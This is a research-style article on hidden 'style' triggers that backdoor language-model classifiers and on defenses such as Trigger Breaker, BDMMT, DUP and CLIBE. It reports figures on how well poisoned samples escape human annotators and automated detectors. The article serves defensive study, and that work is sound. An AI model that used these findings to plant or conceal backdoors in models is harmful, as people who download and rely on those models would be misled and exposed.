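They scored the result with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged reviews that were poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned reviews that the annotators flagged). For the poisoned reviews, F1 was 15.09 out of 100 with the style trigger, 85.37 with rare words and 83.33 with a fixed sentence. The counts can be worked out from these scores and the F1 scores for normal reviews. With the style trigger, the annotators flagged 13 reviews, only 4 of them poisoned, and missed the other 36 poisoned reviews. Picking 13 reviews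 at random would have caught two or three. With rare words, the annotators caught 35 of the 40.

Yan and colleagues repeated this kind of test on StyleBkd, with 50 poisoned and 150 clean reviews and five annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The average of the F1 scores for the two classes was 57, close to the 51 in the original experiment. But crowd workers can be careless. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* describes a trial in which Mechanical Turk workers labeled the sentiment of original film reviews, and the majority was right on only 103 of 199. The researchers then hired graduate students instead. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain Yan and colleagues' result, because their workers scored higher, at 71, on reviews with a sentence-structure trigger.

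*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* describes a more demanding study. Seven students, all native English speakers, completed three tasks:

- They labeled the sentiment of 220 texts, to check whether the poisoned samples really had correct labels.
- They compared 20 original reviews with ten altered versions of each, and rated how similar the meaning and the style were on a scale from 1 to 5.
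- They looked at pages of ten clean and ten poisoned texts and picked out the ones that stood out.

The last task gives the share of poisoned samples that people missed. The table shows this share for the earlier attacks in the study, along with the share of texts whose sentiment matched the intended label.

| Alteration | Poisoned samples missed | Sentiment matched label |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 22.1% | 69.2% |
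| Changed sentence structure | 37.9% | 17.7% |
| Bible style, written by a language model | 36.4% | 86.7% |
| Tweet style, written by a language model | 54.3% | 100% |
| Plain paraphrase by a language model | 93.6% | 100% |

Annotators in the 2025 study missed about 36% of the biblical samples, compared with 90% (36 of 40) in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. The difference is not a failed replication, because the 2025 study did not show its annotators any StyleBkd text. Its biblical samples came from Llama 3, a large language model, which writes in a much heavier style than STRAP. One of its rewrites begins "for behold, the beauty of the tale did shine forth", which would be hard to mistake for an ordinary film review, whereas "The jab is short, carefully placed and precise" could pass for one.

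The annotators also answered different questions. Qi and colleagues asked theirs whether a machine had distorted the text, and fluent biblical prose looks strange but not distorted. Annotators in the 2025 study judged what stood out, which is a better way to catch a strange style. They had also practiced on examples with explanations and read poisoned texts in two earlier tasks, partly alongside the originals. Half of the texts on each page were poisoned, compared with a fifth in the earlier test, and each person's vote was counted separately instead of being combined into a majority decision.

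Formatting may also have mattered. The film review dataset has odd spacing and stray lowercase letters, which can make a normal review look machine-made. The 2025 study fixed the formatting before showing the texts to anyone. Qi and colleagues don't mention doing so, and one of the normal reviews they print still has a space before a comma. Their annotators wrongly flagged nine normal reviews and caught fewer than half as many poisoned ones.

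Someone cleaning a real dataset would probably know less than the trained students and would see far fewer poisoned samples. The test by Qi and colleagues is closer to that situation, but its annotators judged only the text. A real inspector who also checked the labels could notice a negative review marked "positive", however natural its style.

The plain paraphrases show the attacker's trade-off between stealth and success. People missed almost all of them, but as a trigger they had an attack success rate of only 10.9%. Samples that the same language model wrote in a biblical style reached 99.6%, but were much easier to spot.

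### Why automatic measures disagree with people

Because human studies are slow and expensive, most papers also use software to estimate stealth. Qi and colleagues measured perplexity and counted grammatical errors. Their restyled reviews averaged a perplexity of 161.8 and 2.51 errors, compared with 441.2 and 4.56 for reviews with rare-word triggers. Yan and colleagues used a model trained to judge grammar, which accepted 79% of StyleBkd's sentences but only 39% of those with a sentence-structure trigger.

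These results agree with the human tests that found StyleBkd hard to notice, but the measures are unreliable in other cases. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* reports that inserting "I watch this 3D movie" at a random point in film reviews lowers average perplexity by 146, while StyleBkd's rewriting lowers it by 119. By this measure, the inserted sentence produces the more natural text. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* uses the same dataset and the same language model to compute perplexity but finds the opposite, with a drop of 123 for the inserted sentence and 189 for StyleBkd.

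Similarity scores can also be high for triggers that people notice or that leave a review with the wrong sentiment. The inserted sentence scores higher (0.939) than StyleBkd (0.899) on ParaScore, which rates how good a paraphrase is, because an insertion leaves the rest of the review untouched. Yet people caught more than three quarters of those insertions. The sentence-structure trigger scores 0.911, although fewer than a fifth of its samples had the right sentiment. When the researchers plotted ParaScore and a second similarity measure against their annotators' judgments, they found no strong correlation.

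Low perplexity means that a text is fluent, but a fluent text can still stand out from the texts around it. Polished sentences can stand out among untidy reviews, for example, and so can archaic English. Llama 3's biblical rewrites lowered perplexity by 271 and its plain paraphrases by 267, so the two look almost equally natural by this measure, yet people missed 36% of the biblical samples and 94% of the plain ones.

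## What later defenses achieved

ONION looks for words that make a sentence less fluent, but a restyled sentence is often more fluent than the original. Later defenses therefore change how the model is trained, monitor how it responds to each input, or repair or examine the finished model, rather than search for odd words. A defender's options depend on whether they train the model themselves or download it finished.

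### Changing the training

Shen and colleagues at Tencent, who proposed the ASRD measure, also built a defense called Trigger Breaker. It is for people who train their own model on data that may contain poisoned samples, and they don't need to know which samples those are. One part of the method shuffles the words of training sentences. The other part, mixup, takes the internal representations $v_1$ and $v_2$ of two training examples and blends them, along with their labels $y_1$ and $y_2$, in equal parts:

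$$v_m=\tfrac{1}{2}(v_1+v_2),\qquad y_m=\tfrac{1}{2}(y_1+y_2)$$

Blending a biblical review falsely marked "positive" with an ordinary negative review produces an example that is only half biblical and half "positive". The model then learns a weaker association between biblical prose and the "positive" label.

Against the Bible-style attack on BERT, Trigger Breaker reduced the ASRD from 14.72 to 2.14 points on film reviews and from 14.37 to 2.37 on news. Clean accuracy on film reviews was 90.42%, only 1.3 points below what Qi and colleagues measured for a clean BERT. The defense therefore seems to lower accuracy only slightly, although Shen and colleagues don't give the accuracy of the same model without it.

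A defended model can have a low ASRD and still let many restyled texts through. If the clean model's rate really is about 80%, as Shen and colleagues report, the defended model would let through roughly four in five. They give only the difference for the defended models, so the actual rates are unknown.

Shuffling alone reduced the ASRD to 3.14 points, even though it leaves every word in the sentence. If the classifier had learned only biblical vocabulary, shuffling should have made little difference, so word order may also be part of the trigger.

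Trigger Breaker can help against someone who poisons a dataset, but not against the attackers that StyleBkd and LISM assume, because those attackers train the model themselves.

### Checking incoming text

In *BDMMT*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023) describe their method as the first attempt to defend against style triggers, although Trigger Breaker came out the year before. The method is for a defender who has downloaded a finished model and wants to block triggered inputs before the model answers them.

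The method relies on predictions for triggered text being more robust than those for ordinary text. A trigger strongly activates a few neurons tied to the target label, so random damage elsewhere in the model rarely changes the prediction. The prediction for ordinary text depends on many neurons at once, so it shifts more. The defender needs examples of triggered text to learn this difference, but doesn't know the attacker's trigger. Wei and colleagues therefore retrain the suspect model to add their own backdoor, triggered by poetry.

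They then make 100 randomly damaged copies of the retrained model. For each text $x$, they record how far the predicted probability moves between the retrained model $m$ and each copy $m'_i$:

$$c_i(x)=\big|\,p(x,m)-p(x,m'_i)\,\big|,\qquad i=1,\dots,100$$

A small neural network learns to tell poetry samples from clean ones using these 100 numbers. Wei and colleagues expected it to recognize other styles too, because backdoors with similar triggers should behave alike. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs the network caught when the attacker had used a style other than poetry.

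| Attacker's style | Film reviews | News | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 92.1 | 92.9 | 78.8 |
| Song lyrics | 69.6 | 94.4 | 48.4 |
| Shakespeare | 82.6 | 76.3 | 53.3 |
| Tweets | 84.8 | 89.9 | 21.1 |

The detector wrongly flagged between 1.6% and 6.3% of clean texts. The original model still answers every text that passes, so the detector affects normal use only by blocking these clean texts. ONION and two other input filters did much worse in the same tests.

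The film review result for the Bible style slightly overstates the detector's performance, because Wei and colleagues used that case to choose how to damage the copies. The other eleven results don't have this problem, and most of those for film reviews and news are good. The detector was weakest on hate speech, where it missed almost four in five toxic comments written in the style of tweets. That style would also attract the least attention on a discussion site. Wei and colleagues attribute this weakness to meaningless samples in the dataset.

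The method also needs clean data and extra computation. The defender had several thousand clean, labeled sentences, and every incoming text has to pass through the retrained model and all 100 copies.

Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, need only the model and a small set of clean samples. Their detector compares each input's internal representation with those of clean texts. At layer $i$ of the model, the clean representations have mean $c_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, and the distance of an input with representation $f_i(x)$ is

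$$M_i(x)=\sqrt{(f_i(x)-c_i)^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(f_i(x)-c_i)}$$

The detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean texts vary little. It also measures how the representation changes from layer to layer, but this added almost nothing to the detection of style triggers.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on film reviews with a Bible-style trigger. On BERT, it missed 32% of the triggered reviews. On BART, another older language model, and on Llama and Qwen models with about three billion parameters, it missed less than 1%. It wrongly flagged around 6% of clean reviews on all four. A large distance may partly reflect how much biblical prose differs from ordinary film reviews, whether or not the model has a backdoor. That wouldn't stop the detector from blocking attacks, but it might also block harmless people who write unusually.

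### Repairing a suspect model

A defender may prefer to remove the backdoor and keep using the model. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues the training on clean data in the hope that the trigger stops working. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested whether pruning improves on this. They removed some of BERT's attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to each other, and then fine-tuned the remaining model. They compared six ways of choosing which heads to remove.

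For StyleBkd on film reviews, plain fine-tuning left 35.37% of the triggered negative reviews labeled "positive", and the best pruning method left 28.11%. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and no pruning left 28.22%. Results for that method varied by several points, so there is no real difference between it and pruning. Pruning preserved accuracy slightly better, at 92.83% compared with 91.29%.

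Without a clean model for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 28% is correct answers to reviews whose meaning the rewriting had changed. Some of it may be, so fine-tuning may have removed more of the backdoor than it seems. But fine-tuning took over 60,000 clean training samples, far more than most people who download a model will have.

Hu and colleagues report much lower rates with the repair step of DUP. They copy the backdoored model and train the copy (the student) on the inputs that their detector has flagged, pushing its answers away from those of the original (the teacher). They also train it on clean samples with correct labels so that it stays useful. The combined loss is

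$$L=-\lambda_{1}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher}\big)+\lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{clean}}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' predictions differ on flagged inputs, $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean samples, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance forgetting against accuracy.

After DUP's repair, the style trigger's attack success rate was 5.81% on BERT, 3.18% on BART and 0% on Llama and Qwen, with clean accuracy between 87% and 92%. Another defense in the same comparison barely weakened the backdoor in Llama and Qwen, but their accuracy was 2.6 and 4.2 points higher, respectively, than with DUP, so the repair probably reduces accuracy noticeably in those models. When Hu and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to hide the poisoned samples from the detector, the success rate on BERT rose to 12.28%.

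A rate of exactly 0% looks too good, because an accurate classifier should label a review "positive" if the rewriting has made it positive. A model that never does so may have learned to label all biblical prose "negative". The loss encourages this because, with only two labels, moving away from the teacher's "positive" means moving toward "negative". The repaired model might then mislabel favorable reviews in biblical style, and a test on ordinary reviews would not detect these errors.

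DUP also needs flagged inputs to train the student on. A defender who has just downloaded a model and has not yet received any triggered text has none.

*BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a large language model to generate triggers for repairing the backdoored model. It reports an attack success rate of 11.25% for a style trigger after the repair, with a clean accuracy of 89.54%. Across all tests, the method preserved an average of 96.3% of the original accuracy. The method depends on first finding the attacker's target label. Without that step, the style trigger's success rate was 84 percentage points higher.

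### CLIBE: testing the weights

Zeng and colleagues wanted to find a backdoor before anyone uses it. They assume the defender runs a site such as Hugging Face and has each model's weights and a large collection of general text, but no poisoned samples or triggered inputs.

CLIBE looks for a small change to the model's weights that activates the backdoor, rather than searching for trigger words. Zeng and colleagues reason that a backdoor creates a strong path to the target label, which ordinary text leaves inactive. A slight change to the weights can activate that path for almost any text. Changing the weights can also make a clean model mislabel a few texts, but the change should work less well on other texts.

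The defender first collects reference texts that the suspect model confidently assigns to some label $s$. Zeng and colleagues took up to 500 per label from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then pick another label $t$ and use no more than 80 of the texts to adjust the weights in one attention layer until the model assigns those texts to $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda L_{\text{cluster}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

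The first term falls as the model moves the texts towards $t$, and the second falls as their internal representations become more alike. Each $\delta_i$ is the relative change to one column of weights. The limit $\epsilon$ matters because a large enough change would make any model give every text the same label.

Next, the defender runs the altered model on the reference texts that played no part in the adjustment. For each one, CLIBE computes how far the score $g_t$ for the suspect label exceeds the highest score for any other label:

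$$d(x)=g_t(x)-\max_{y\neq t}g_y(x)$$

If the change has opened a backdoor, these differences should lie close together, because the same path determines the answer for every text. CLIBE divides the range of possible values into intervals of width 0.5 and calculates the entropy from the share $p_i$ of values in each:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Low entropy means that the values are concentrated in a few intervals. The defender repeats the procedure for every pair of labels and keeps the lowest entropy. CLIBE reports a backdoor if this is below 2.0, roughly the entropy of a standard normal distribution measured in the same way. Of the two BERT toxicity classifiers that Zeng and colleagues examined closely, the backdoored one scored 1.11 and the clean one 2.89.

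Zeng and colleagues support the idea with a proof for a very simple network and artificial data. Under their assumptions, some small weight change can make the backdoored network misclassify most inputs, but no small change can do this to the clean one. Real language models don't meet these assumptions, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

One of those experiments left out the weight change and measured the entropy of the original models. On news data, CLIBE then caught 1 of 40 BERT models with a style backdoor, compared with 39 when it changed the weights. The choice of entropy mattered less, since another statistic caught slightly more of the style backdoors in the same test. Zeng and colleagues preferred entropy because it is harder for an attacker to manipulate.

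### How CLIBE compares with trigger inversion

The main test used the 320 models that Zeng and colleagues had backdoored with their rebuilt version of LISM. Each row of the table covers 40 of these models and 40 clean ones. The last three columns give F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Dataset | Backdoored models CLIBE found | Clean models CLIBE flagged | F1, CLIBE | F1, PICCOLO | F1, DBS |
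|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film reviews | 40 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.261 | 0.456 |
| BERT | Yelp reviews | 40 | 2 | 0.976 | 0.581 | 0.557 |
| BERT | Toxic comments | 38 | 0 | 0.974 | 0.245 | 0.000 |
| BERT | News | 39 | 3 | 0.951 | 0.128 | 0.240 |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 40 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.128 | 1.000 |
| RoBERTa | Yelp reviews | 37 | 1 | 0.948 | 0.245 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa | Toxic comments | 36 | 4 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
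| RoBERTa | News | 34 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.000 | 0.130 |

The paper prints 0.681 for PICCOLO on Yelp reviews with BERT, but the detection and false alarm rates beside it give 0.581.

CLIBE found 304 of the 320 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 11 clean ones. The comparison gave PICCOLO and DBS an advantage, because Zeng and colleagues set each method's threshold to the value that gave the best F1 while flagging no more than 10% of clean models. They kept CLIBE's threshold at 2.0 throughout.

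DBS matched CLIBE in one setting, RoBERTa models trained on film reviews, where it made no mistakes. When RoBERTa models were trained on Yelp reviews with the same trigger styles, DBS found only 1 of 40 backdoored models. Perhaps the film-review models relied on a few recurring words, which DBS could find. A defender cannot know in advance whether a model is one of these easy cases, so a clean result from DBS is weak evidence that the model has no style trigger.

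CLIBE still worked when Zeng and colleagues replaced a fifth of the reference collection with triggered texts, and when ChatGPT wrote the reference texts. It also detected 46 of 48 models in which the style trigger worked only on news items about one topic. The researchers designed three attacks to evade their own method, including one based on a technique from the LISM paper. All three failed, but an outside attacker might do better.

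On a single graphics card, CLIBE took about six and a half minutes to scan a BERT model with two labels and thirteen minutes to scan one with four. It doesn't alter the deployed model, so accuracy on clean inputs stays the same. CLIBE also doesn't remove backdoors, and a false alarm may lead the defender to reject a clean model.

### A scan of 49 public models

Zeng and colleagues also ran CLIBE on 49 language models from Hugging Face, all with more than 100 downloads a month. Three scored below the threshold of 2.0. Two of these were just under it, at about 1.9, and made few mistakes on texts with several kinds of trigger, so they were probably false alarms. At the false alarm rate in the main test, one would expect about two false alarms among 49 clean models.

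The third model, a BERT toxicity classifier with over 190,000 downloads in a month, scored 1.1. The suspected trigger was a machine-written continuation added to the end of a comment, rather than a writing style. The model misclassified 96% of the test texts with such continuations. Zeng and colleagues reported it to Hugging Face, which thanked them and suggested discussing the model on its forum.

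This is a good reason to distrust the model, but it doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. A toxicity classifier might also fail on these texts because the added sentences make the insult harder to detect. Running the same texts through clean toxicity classifiers would help tell the two explanations apart.

The scan also doesn't measure how common real attacks are. Zeng and colleagues chose popular models rather than a random sample of the more than 800,000 on the site, and they don't know how many backdoors CLIBE missed. Even if the sample had been random and the one suspicious model were a confirmed attack, the true share could be from less than 0.1% to about 11%.

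### Limits of the detectors

CLIBE, DUP and mutation testing all require the model's weights. Someone who uses a model through a company's website or programming interface can't run these checks and has to rely on the company to do so.

The tests with style triggers also used classifiers, even when the underlying model was Llama or Qwen. A classifier has a short list of labels, so CLIBE can try each pair in turn. A model that writes replies can produce almost anything, so the defender has to guess what kind of harmful output to look for. Zeng and colleagues adapted CLIBE to search for toxic replies and detected between 80% and 100% of the backdoored text generators they tested, but those backdoors had word triggers and the largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. In later work on generative models, Wei and colleagues found that input filters detect style triggers much less often than inserted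 words or sentences.

Good results on a standard set of models may not carry over to models that an attacker has trained differently. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that the success of detectors such as PICCOLO and DBS depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the backdoor. They did not test CLIBE or style triggers, however.
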